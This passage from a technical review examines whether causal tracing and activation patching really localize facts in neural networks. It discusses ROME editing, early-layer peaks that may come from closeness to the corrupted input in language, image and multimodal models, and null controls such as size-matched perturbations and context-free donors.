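### The last token of the name

The evidence for the last subject token holds up better under replacement. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, again five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle tokens of the subject:

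| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Replacement raises the last token's share on both scores, so noise does not seem to make this token stand out. The choice of score matters more. With logit differences, the last token has less total effect than the middle tokens under noise, and only slightly more under replacement. These totals also include the lowest windows, which contain the first MLP and provide little evidence about recall. A sum over the middle layers alone would test the claim better.

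The pattern persisted when Meng and colleagues also corrupted the next token, so the boundary between corrupted and clean text doesn't explain it. The effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model losing part of the relation it had to complete.

Their examples also show why the last token often matters, but not always. For "NTFS", a file system developed by Microsoft, the decisive MLP outputs are at the final letter, when the whole acronym is available. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" contributes little. The same is true of "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", and the model may be predicting France from that word alone. The important position seems to be the first token at which the name provides enough information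 for the answer. This is often the last token, but an average over 1,000 prompts doesn't show the exceptions.

### Irregular traces, and grammar as a comparison

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the broader idea that MLP weights store facts like entries in a memory as an oversimplification. Part of their case is that causal traces are less regular than the averaged heat map suggests. Many individual facts do not show the separation between MLP effects at the name and attention effects at the end of the prompt. One example, from the original paper's figures, has strong MLP effects at both places. When Niu, Liu and colleagues averaged over many facts in GPT-2 XL, the separation reappeared, but there was also a weaker MLP effect at the end of the prompt.

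These irregularities are evidence against a single mechanism for recalling every fact. They do not show that the peak in the average trace is false, because individual traces are noisy and the model may retrieve different facts in different ways.

Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical agreement in the same model, with the same settings. For determiner–noun agreement, as in "this student", the two separate sites disappeared. For subject–verb agreement, MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at around layer 25. They present these results as evidence that the division of labour is unstable.

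The same result also gives some support to the original claim. If noise and window restoration always produced an MLP peak in the middle layers, the peak should have appeared for grammar too. Its absence makes it less likely that noise and restoration alone explain the peak for facts. However, determiners such as "this" are single tokens, whereas many names have several, so the comparison cannot rule out a peak that arises when the model assembles a long, noisy name.

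In a separate argument, Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they distinguish from knowledge. They applied an existing method for finding "knowledge neurons" for facts and found two neurons in the language model BERT that track whether a determiner is singular or plural. Silencing these neurons shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The neurons also responded to words such as "scattered", which merely tend to occur with plural nouns. The dispute is partly about the word "knowledge", and MLPs could store patterns of word use and still supply "Seattle" after "Space Needle".

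### Whether editing can confirm the location

Meng and colleagues did not rely on tracing alone. They also developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing the second weight matrix W of a single MLP. They treat this matrix as a memory that turns a key, standing for the subject, into a value, standing for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute the subject's key k and search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

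W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records how keys vary over ordinary text and helps protect other memories. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended.

In GPT-2 XL, edits at layer 18 made the new answer more likely than the old one in all test cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the causal tracing results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

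A successful edit shows where a new output can override the model's answer, which need not be where the original answer came from. The editing formula produces the chosen value for any matrix W, including one that never held the fact. Suppose three middle MLPs each add 1 unit of evidence for "Seattle". An edit that adds 5 units for "Paris" in some other layer will change the answer while leaving those MLPs intact.

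Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing effect at a layer predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, editing one layer at a time. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

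The 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes mostly from the contrast between the last layer and all the others. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The paper's regression errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all edits, roughly what would result if edits nearly always worked at eight layers and nearly always failed at the ninth. Success varied so little among the other eight layers that tracing had almost nothing to predict there.

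The conclusion also holds for success on paraphrases, a score with more room to vary. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that score, and tracing added 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing helped most when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, as the trace also uses, but it still added only about 3 points.

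These results are a good reason not to use tracing to choose which layer to edit, but they do not show that the trace is an artifact. In the example with 5 units for "Paris", a perfectly accurate trace would be just as useless for predicting the edit. Hase and colleagues draw the same distinction and still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. The two papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT for opposite points, one that layers are nearly interchangeable and the other that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage.

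Successful editing also does little to confirm the trace. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B, which a standard method had picked out as the place that encodes truthfulness. With a simple edit, these heads worked much better than random ones, but when the researchers optimised the edit for each set, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough to match fine-tuning across the whole model. These experiments involved truthfulness and attention heads rather than stored facts and MLPs, but ROME also optimises the value it inserts, so its success is open to the same doubt.

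ROME's edits are also narrower than a change of belief. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada after an edit, but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. This fits equally well with the model storing the two directions separately and with the edit overriding an answer for one form of prompt.

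### Facts that seem to sit in layers 1 to 3

Hase and colleagues also argue that ROME succeeds even though tracing places many facts outside the layers ROME edits. For one group of these facts, the tracing effect peaks in layers 1 to 3 of GPT-J, counting from 1. These are the only layers whose five-layer windows include the first MLP, so restoring the identity of the name could be enough to produce the peaks.

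The paper's appendix on window size fits this explanation. With ten-layer windows, the early peaks cluster at layer 5, and they move toward layer 1 as the window narrows. The shortened windows at the input end of the network explain this movement, but something in the lowest layers must still have a strong enough effect to produce the peaks.

Leaving the first MLP out of every window would test whether it causes the early peaks. If the peaks disappeared, tracing would place fewer facts outside the usual editing range. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 would not change, because its window covers layers 4 to 8 and already excludes the first MLP.

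### A verdict on each part of the claim

The advantage of the last subject token has fairly good support as an average. It does not depend on noise or on the boundary of the corruption, but it depends heavily on the score, and names like "Mitsubishi Electric" are clear exceptions.

There is moderate evidence that MLPs at the name contribute to recall, but only weak evidence that they store the fact. The freezing experiment and the contrast with attention both suggest that the model's answer depends on what these MLPs add. But the frozen outputs may themselves cause some damage, and none of the tracing results here show whether the MLPs retrieve "Seattle" or prepare "Space Needle" for retrieval elsewhere.

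The evidence gives weak to moderate support for recall in a broad region of middle layers, and none for recall in a particular layer. The first MLP does not explain the peak, and the peak's absence in the grammar experiments suggests that the method does not produce it automatically. But much of the peak's height depends on using noise and on restoring several layers together. A clear peak under replacement, measured in logit differences with one layer restored at a time, would be much stronger evidence, but Zhang and Nanda found little or no peak in that setting.

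## Early-layer claims in other language, image and multimodal studies

Researchers have also reported that early layers are decisive in other tasks and other kinds of model. Most of these layers are at the corrupted tokens, only a few steps after the corruption, so the patch may have worked by undoing it. One paper offers this explanation for its own result.

### A swapped word in an instruction

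In *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025) gave the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B a prompt with two conflicting statements, first that the capital of France is Paris and then that it is Berlin. The prompt then introduces "the correct answer" and repeats the start of the sentence about the capital. For the corrupted run, they changed "correct" to "incorrect", which makes the model prefer Berlin. They then restored one attention or MLP output at a time and measured how much the logit difference between the two cities recovered.

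Effects at the swapped word were strong in layers 2 to 9. The paper says this is probably because patching "restores the prompt to its uncorrupted state". It gives a similar reason for the strong effects at the last token in layers 6 to 15, where a patch may simply align the prediction with that of the clean run.

The explanation is plausible but can't be literally true. Restoring one component's output leaves the embedding of "incorrect" in place, so the patch only adds evidence that the word was "correct". A component could add that evidence by passing on the word's identity or by computing what the instruction asks for, and layers 2 to 9 are half the network, so both could happen there. The experiment uses only two questions, each with the statements in both orders, and has no null baseline. The effects were stronger when the false statement came first, although the swapped word was the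 same, so closeness to the corrupted input alone does not determine their size.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) also does not infer location from an early effect. The study patched 48 pairs of runs one layer at a time and compared the five most likely next tokens with those of the unpatched run. It reports an overlap of 97% for patches in the first layers and about 67% by layer 32. The paper attributes the small early effect to the additive residual stream.

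### The text encoder of an image generator

To generate a picture from a caption, Stable Diffusion first turns the caption into vectors with a text encoder, which has 12 blocks and comes from a model called CLIP. A second network, the UNet, uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture step by step. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the caption's subject, such as "Van Gogh" in a request for a house in his style. They then restored one attention or MLP output at a time in the encoder and scored how well the resulting picture matched the caption.

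Only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject restored the correct image, and this held for objects, styles, colours and actions. Sample images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, showed the same pattern.

No other component in the encoder is closer to the corruption than the first attention layer, which reads the noised embedding directly. The patch is at a noised position, and the last subject token was usually the only one noised because the objects, colours and actions in the test captions were all single words. The paper doesn't discuss closeness to the corruption as an explanation, and there appears to be no published test of it.

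A simple calculation shows how closeness could produce a single site. Suppose that the subject's embedding has length 1, the noise has length 3, and the first attention output has length A in both runs but points in unrelated directions. If all these vectors are at right angles, restoring the attention output leaves a state whose cosine with the clean state is

√((1 + A²) ÷ (10 + A²))

| Length of the attention output | Cosine before the patch | Cosine after the patch |
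|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

If the attention output is much longer than the embedding, restoring it makes the state almost clean even though the embedding is still noisy. Restoring a later component replaces only one term in a sum that already contains a large corrupted term. Tracing would then show a single decisive site at the start of the encoder, even if the layer there did little more than pass the word on. Measuring the lengths of these vectors would show whether this applies to Stable Diffusion.

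The scoring may also have made the site look more exclusive than it is, because it would exclude any weaker ones. Basu and colleagues counted a site as causal only if it scored above a cut-off, which they set using human ratings of ten captions per attribute.

In their editing experiments, changing the output matrix of the first attention layer removed a style or an object from the pictures, while the same kind of edit in the other 11 attention layers did not. In GPT-J, by contrast, edits had worked at nearly every layer. This difference makes the editing results look like better evidence, but an edit at the first layer is close to a change of caption, because it makes the layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it would to "painting". The edit's failures fit this reading. The caption "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh", still produced the style after the edit. Replacing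 the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal did not remove the tower from pictures of Paris scenery. The generator could evidently still draw what the edit was supposed to remove when the caption described it in other words.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing in newer generators. They found the single site again in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. They concluded that it arises only when a generator uses a CLIP encoder alone.

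The first layer stood out in only some of the four generators, so the encoder must matter as well as closeness to the damage. However, the encoder also affects how much damage one patch can undo. SD-XL combines two encoders, and restoring a layer in one leaves the other's output corrupted. DeepFloyd uses the T5 encoder, in which tokens also attend to later tokens. Noise can therefore reach words both before and after the subject, and a patch at one token repairs none of them. According to the follow-up, edits based on the last subject token fail in T5 because the tokens after the subject hold essential information about it.

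Closeness to the corrupted input and differences between encoders could therefore both explain the results. Restoring the first attention layers of both SD-XL encoders together would help to distinguish these explanations. If the site reappeared, it would not be specific to models that use a single CLIP encoder.

The follow-up also introduced a method that involves no damage or repair. It gives a few of the UNet's cross-attention layers, which read the caption's vectors, a different caption from the rest. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the caption for two neighbouring layers was enough to change the picture, starting at layer 6 for objects and facts and at layer 8 for styles. Closeness to a corruption can't explain this result. However, the result concerns where the UNet uses the caption and doesn't test the claim about the encoder.

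### Questions about pictures

The vision-language model LLaVA converts an image into 576 vectors and places them in front of the question. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson et al., 2024) investigated where LLaVA stores the facts it needs for questions such as which city "this building" is in.

They first added noise to all the image vectors and to the words that refer to the picture. Restoring windows of ten layers recovered nothing, which they attribute to the large amount of noise. This null result is not evidence about where the facts are, because patching one position leaves hundreds of others corrupted.

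They then left the picture intact and corrupted only the question. With a picture of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture to answer. Restoring one MLP at a time now worked at the replaced words in the first four layers. A multimodal version of the model Phi-2 gave similar results. Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models.

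The corrupted run still contains a clean picture of the Space Needle, so to answer "Seattle", the model needs only to recover that the question is about the building in the picture. The four layers include the first MLP, whose output largely identifies the token. Restoring it could therefore bring back the word "building", and later layers could then recognise the Space Needle and recall its city. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and no published work appears to attribute the result to the restored layers' closeness to the corrupted input.

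One finding supports the original interpretation. LLaVA's first attention layer attends strongly from the question's words to the last 36 or so image vectors, so the early MLPs may already have information about the building. Patching from a run with the same question and a picture of the Eiffel Tower would test this. An answer of "Paris" would mean that the patch carries something about the picture, and "Seattle" would mean that it carries only the words of the question.

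The comparison with text-only models has a similar problem. In LLaMA, the same method found causal MLPs in layers 4 to 7, and only with windows of at least five layers. But the corrupted words in LLaMA were names, which a model may have to assemble from several tokens, while in LLaVA they were common phrases such as "this building". The LLaVA results suggest that the choice of words matters. When a question also contained a textual clue, such as a year, the sites at that clue extended into the middle layers and appeared only with windows of at least six layers. The early sites may reflect which words the researchers replaced more than whether the model was given a picture.

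Basu and colleagues also edited one early MLP at a time, which raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on questions that LLaVA had got wrong. Edits in the middle and late layers had a smaller but still substantial effect. As in GPT-J, successful editing can't confirm the location.

When the image itself is damaged, restoring early layers does not always recover the most accuracy. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, to photographs, then restored one attention or MLP output at a time in the image encoders of three models. The best location depended on the model. Only one component, an MLP at the output end of Ovis2's encoder, far from the damaged pixels, recovered more than about half of the lost accuracy.

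They also moved every image vector at a chosen layer toward its clean value, and accuracy rose in proportion. They infer that a perfect correction at a single layer would close the gap. The architecture guarantees that result, but the steady rise in accuracy under partial correction is a finding about the models.

Patching a position that was not corrupted avoids the problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer that counts objects. The clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Patching the clean state of the rectangle's token into the corrupted run raised the count from 1 to 2 in layers 7 and 8, but never to 3. The rectangle is in both images, so the patch must have carried information about the squares that the rectangle's token had collected.

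### A language model that fills in masked words

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model in which each position can attend to all the others. They gave it factual statements with the object masked, and for the corrupted run they also masked the subject. They then restored activations at the subject tokens, the same positions they had corrupted.

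When they restored whole blocks, recovery was between 0.946 and 1.012 whichever layers they chose. Recovery this high is nearly guaranteed, because they replaced the complete states at every corrupted token and the handover in this model comes only around layers 25 to 28. The choice of layers made a difference only when they restored the MLP outputs alone:

| Restored at the subject tokens | Whole blocks | MLP outputs only |
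|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–8 | 0.946 | 0.917 |
| Layers 18–25 | 1.012 | 0.207 |
| Layers 0–8, with layers 18–25 held at corrupted values | 0.019 | 0.148 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the early MLPs look up the fact. They call the late peak in their window plot an artefact of stacking layers, because no single MLP there has an effect above about 0.03. But no single early MLP does either, so by this criterion both peaks would be artefacts. The better evidence for their conclusion is that the early MLPs jointly recover over four times as much as the late ones.

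Closeness to the corrupted input also predicts that contrast. If the early MLPs only restated the masked name, their outputs would still reach the later layers in time for those layers to look up the fact. The paper does not consider this alternative. Its simplest version, in which the first MLP alone restates the name, fails because restoring only that MLP gave −0.015. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together gave 0.781, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 0.943.

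The blocking experiment is less informative than it looks. Holding the late states at their corrupted values undid the early repair, which shows that hardly any of the information had left the subject tokens before those layers. In the reverse experiment, Guo and colleagues restored the late layers while holding the early ones at corrupted values, and recovery stayed at 1.012. It could not have changed, because a patch at layer 18 doesn't affect the layers below it, which were already corrupted.

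Their strongest evidence for early computation comes from the first attention layer, which recovered 0.238 by itself. In that layer, 84% of the effect remained when the subject tokens could attend only to the relation words, such as "was born in", and 3% remained when each subject token could attend only to itself. A patch that merely supplied the name again should have shown the opposite pattern. The relation words are intact in both runs, so the patch isn't undoing any damage to them.

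This result still doesn't show that the patch carries the particular fact. Before the first layer, the relation words have the same vectors in both runs, so a patch restricted to them changes only how much attention each one receives. That might raise the probability of all suitable answers, such as all cities. Patching from a statement with the same relation but a different subject would test this.

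### Typos in arithmetic problems

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) studied why language models fail on arithmetic word problems that contain typos, scanning errors or similar damage. The researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer with its clean value and counted how many of the failed problems the model then solved. Recovery was highest at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B, in samples of 50 and 100 pairs.

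The signs of failure appeared in much later layers. The researchers measured how far each model's hidden states on a damaged problem were from those on the clean version, and compared the problems the model still solved with those it got wrong. In Phi-3.5, the two groups looked alike through layer 14 for most kinds of damage and differed most at layers 28 to 32.

Closeness to the corrupted input would explain both findings. An early patch replaces the damaged problem before the model has worked on it and before the effects of the damage have built up over many layers. Labiosa and colleagues come near this explanation when they describe early layers as "where restoration is cheapest". But they call the early peak a "causal window" and do not test whether it depends on closeness.

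The study included two controls. Restoring every layer repaired 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, which checks that the procedure works. Patching in random noise gave a floor for comparison. Neither control addresses the effect of closeness to the corrupted input, because a clean early state contains the intact problem and random noise contains nothing useful.

The length of the answers may also favour early patches. These models write out their reasoning, and each new token attends to the prompt's keys and values in every layer. If a patch covers the prompt but not the new tokens, it cleans only the keys and values in later layers. In a 32-layer model, a patch after the first layer cleans those of 31 layers, a patch after the eighth cleans those of 24, and a patch after the twenty-eighth cleans those of 4. Recovery could therefore fall as the patch moves deeper, even if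 every layer were equally important.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer was number 23 of 48, which repaired 82.1% of failures, so this model does not fit a simple preference for the earliest layers. The early and middle thirds of the network did about equally well, at 73.1% and 71.1%, while the last third repaired 42.3%. However, random noise repaired 20.5% of failures in this model, so the exact location of the peak is doubtful.

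Labiosa and colleagues also trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to compensate for the damage. They report that adapters worked worst in the layers their diagnostics had flagged. Their results support this only weakly for the patching peak in Phi-3.5. Adapters in layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered accuracy on damaged problems by 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points, but those in layers 10–14, above the peak, lowered it by 5.3. An adapter also has to infer the intended text from the damaged text, while a patch supplies the clean state directly, so the adapters' failure doesn't show whether the peak is false.

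Restoring damaged and undamaged tokens separately would be more informative. Garg and Beck do this in pretrained models. They use only word replacements and misspellings that keep the number of tokens the same, and they patch mostly at every fifth layer. Labiosa and colleagues don't report separate results for damaged and undamaged tokens, so the recovery at their early peaks could come entirely from restoring the damaged words.

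## Controls and null baselines that expose the artifact

Patching in random noise for comparison, as Labiosa and colleagues did, cannot expose false localization. Restoring the corrupted tokens at the embedding layer repairs the answer in any network, while patching noise into the same place does not. The embedding layer therefore passes a noise control just as a real site would, even though localization there is known to be false.

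A control can expose false localization only if the embedding layer fails it. Several standard controls don't meet this condition, although they rule out other errors.

### Changing the donor

The donor is the run that supplies the patched value. Gao and Gao varied the donor to check that their patches carried the class of a sentence, such as compliment or complaint. Replacing one example sentence in Qwen3-4B's prompt with a sentence of the other class moved the margin by −2.87 nats. Patching only the label tokens' keys from that prompt, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced −2.35 nats of that shift. Using a new sentence of the same class and length instead moved the margin by +0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06 nats.

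This rules out the possibility that any new sentence would have had the same effect. But copying in the new sentence's embeddings would pass this control too, since it would also give −2.87 in one case and +0.08 in the other. Their result avoids false localization because they patched the label tokens, which are the same in both prompts.

Researchers can also use a donor to test whether a patch carries a particular computation. Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B on sums with clock times in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Removing five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of task. The leading head was in the first layer, and restoring its clean output at the prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the head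 matters for time arithmetic.

Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt (the donor) into a matching subtraction prompt (the target). The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose by 1.338 nats when the donor required the same computation as the target. The patch evidently carried general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition. The head may still contribute to addition in its own prompt, since its output can be useful there without working in a different prompt.

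A donor with different tokens is a stricter control, because it can't repair an answer by putting the original tokens back. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, showed models patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats the first, and asked them to complete a new one. The target prompt had one example and the donor had ten. Wessel patched a group of "symbolic induction" heads, which are thought to carry the rule, at the last position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 prompts:

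| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Induction heads, donor with the same tokens | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction heads, donor with other tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the gain did not depend on the tokens at all. When the tokens were changed, 69% of the gain remained in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so some of what these heads carry in those two models is specific to the tokens. The control shows that the patch contains the rule in a form that works for new tokens. It cannot show that these heads computed the rule, because earlier heads may have supplied it.

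### Random heads and fair selection

Any large enough intervention may change an answer, so researchers also compare their chosen heads with random ones. Gao and Gao drew equally many random heads from the same layers. Removing 20 heads that read the labels reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads changed it by +0.02. Other heads write a sentence's class into the label token. The top 20 of these carried 64–92% of the effect in patching experiments, so patching alone would have made six named ones look indispensable, but removing those six had no more effect than removing six random heads.

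This control can also support a claim about early layers. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 of Qwen3-4B detect repeated labels, and their result appears along a direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Removing these heads lowered the signal from +18.3 to −0.3. Removing sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. Removing sixteen heads chosen for a related copying behaviour, which is a stricter control because those heads do similar work, changed it by about 4.

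Random control heads must come from layers similar to those of the heads being tested. Wessel matched only the number of heads. In Gemma, the leading induction and retrieval heads are in layers 12 to 25, but nearly half of the model's heads are in lower layers. At the last position, less information that differs between donor and target has reached these lower heads. Patching them may have little effect for that reason alone, which makes the null too easy to beat.

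The null should also go through the same selection as the result. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled several answers to the same prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B, then patched a state from a correct run into a wrong one. At the best layer, this corrected 33.3% of 24 trials. Patching from a correct run on another prompt corrected 12.5%, as did patching from a different wrong run on the same prompt. Sampling again without patching gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

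However, 33.3% is the best result from 28 layers. If the true rate were 12.5% in every layer and the layers were independent, the best of them would reach 33.3% about one time in six. The study's figures for a single patch at layer 20 also range from 12.5% to 33.3%, so the advantage over the controls is doubtful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a fairer design that patches random activations into every head, ranks the heads by how well these work, and then patches the top-ranked heads together, so the null benefits from selection as much as the real result does.

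### Perturbations of equal size in the same place

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, developed a null for ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine state-space blocks with attention blocks. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds a perturbation to the residual stream:

Δ = x̄ − x

For the null, they added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The perturbation keeps its size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles per block and tested all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the 12 blocks in the smallest model:

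| Block | Type | Real ablation | Shuffled null |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B1 | State-space | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 |

L2B4 would have ranked as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study, but a meaningless perturbation of equal size did at least as much harm there as the real ablation. After correction for multiple tests, the real ablation did more damage than the null perturbation only at L3B3, the last block. A block labeled L3B3 also passed this test in both larger models, although it comes earlier in its stage there.

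The test can detect content where there is more of it. In two image classifiers that use only attention, seven of 12 layers and eight of 12 blocks differed significantly from their nulls. Without this positive control, the near-agreement in MambaVision might mean only that the test is too weak.

The table also shows why a null must match the location. The perturbations at L2B1 and L2B5 are about the same size relative to the residual stream, but the one at L2B5 does about seven times as much harm. If we used L2B1's null as the baseline for both, L2B5 would seem to contribute 0.58 − 0.11 = 0.47 points of its own. Subtracting its own null instead leaves −0.04. Location matters even more in restoration experiments, where the same kind of patch at layer 0 has no effect at an intact token and a large effect at a corrupted token.

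A size-matched null can be too harsh, especially near the input. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, the shuffled perturbation caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, so Kousar and Zia also ran a null that keeps every value in its channel and flips signs at random. This null gave much the same results as shuffling in MambaVision.

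Agreement with the null does not prove that a block contributes nothing. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest model together lowered the score by 20.6 points. Shuffled perturbations in the same six blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the shuffles kept the perturbations aligned with one another. Together, the blocks evidently carry information that testing them one at a time misses.

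### A donor without context

For an early peak at a corrupted token, the most useful null would put the token back without anything the model has computed from the rest of the prompt. One can obtain it by running the clean token so that it attends only to itself and the start of the text, and then patching the resulting value into the corrupted run. The difference

recovery with the clean value − recovery with the context-free value

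estimates how much of the repair depends on context. At the embedding layer both recoveries are 1 and the difference is 0, so this control does identify a site known to be false.

The closest published use is Guo and colleagues' experiment on LLaDA. When each token of the name could attend only to itself, the first attention layer lost almost all of its effect.

If the context-free value works just as well, the result is harder to interpret in higher layers. A model may be able to recall that Paris is in France from "Paris" alone, which would still count as recall. If the context-free value works badly, it may be because later layers were never trained on such states. For a name of several tokens, letting those tokens attend only to one another would separate assembling the name from using the rest of the sentence.

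A network with random weights is another possible null. Because it is untrained, any pattern in its heat map must come from the architecture or the experiment. It would reproduce, for example, the exact result that Gao and Gao proved for any transformer. A whole heat map would need a different score, because the gap between clean and corrupted runs may be close to zero in a network that hasn't been trained to produce the answer. The score could instead measure how far a patch moves all the output scores toward those of the clean run. Untrained attention also spreads information differently from trained attention, so this null would not show exactly where a trained model's handover layer should be.

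### A score that undoing the damage cannot raise

A better score can expose the artifact without a new donor. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. For example, the clean prompt might contain 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt 12 and 61. If a patch restores the number 99, the model should answer "99". If the patch carries only the information that the first number is larger, the model should answer "12", the number now in that position. They would count only "12" as a success.

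This score exposed a problem with patching whole states. The model processes numbers digit by digit, and the researchers patched the last digit of the second number after layer 13. The patch succeeded in 98.0% of 400 cases when judged by the first digit of the answer, but in only 11.5% when judged by the whole number. In one case the clean prompt had 71 and 89, the corrupted prompt had 71 and 52, and the patched model answered "59". The patch changed which number the model chose, but it also copied the 9 from the clean prompt. Patching a single direction in the same state succeeded in 79.0% of cases by the first digit and 78.5% by the whole number, so this patch transferred the result of the comparison with hardly any of the clean prompt's digits.

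Counting answers protects against false localization. Hindupur and colleagues also report a recovery ratio based on the logits of "12" and "61", but this ratio would equal 1 even if a patch restored the entire input. The method also needs a task in which the restored information and the restored input lead to different answers. It would not work for "The Space Needle is in downtown", where both lead to "Seattle".

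### Following the path

Path controls test which later components a repair depends on. The simplest one restores values only in a narrow band of layers, as Gao and Gao did with the label tokens' keys. This shows when other positions read the restored information, but not when the model computed it.

Another control is to hold later components at their unpatched values while the patch runs. Gao and Gao replaced the sentence that Qwen3-4B had to classify, which moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced −0.53 nats of that shift. Holding the attention queries in layers 24 to 35 reduced the effect to −0.04 nats, so these heads act almost entirely by changing the queries of later heads. Holding the late MLPs instead strengthened the effect to −0.66 nats, because those MLPs normally reduce it.

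Holding components at their corrupted-run values can also guarantee a result. Information can leave a corrupted token only through attention, so if a researcher restores that token and then holds all later attention outputs at every other position, recovery falls to zero in any transformer when the answer is read from a different token. The held set therefore has to be small, and the researcher should compare it with a similar set from nearby layers. Meng and colleagues' check with frozen MLPs needs the same caution.

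A further problem arises when a patch includes more than the component of interest. Hindupur and colleagues found that restoring a single head in layer 14 did almost nothing while the rest of the state was corrupted. For comparisons of three numbers, they therefore restored each head together with the whole state from layer 13 at the same position. Their plot also shows the effect of restoring that state alone, the co-patch baseline. The head's own share is

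recovery with the state and the head − recovery with the state alone

If the state alone gave 0.80 and adding the head gave 0.85, the head would have added 0.05. In a plot without the baseline, the head would appear to contribute all 0.85. The baseline can't show what the head would do under other conditions, because the 0.05 may depend on the rest of the state being intact.

### Checks on the design

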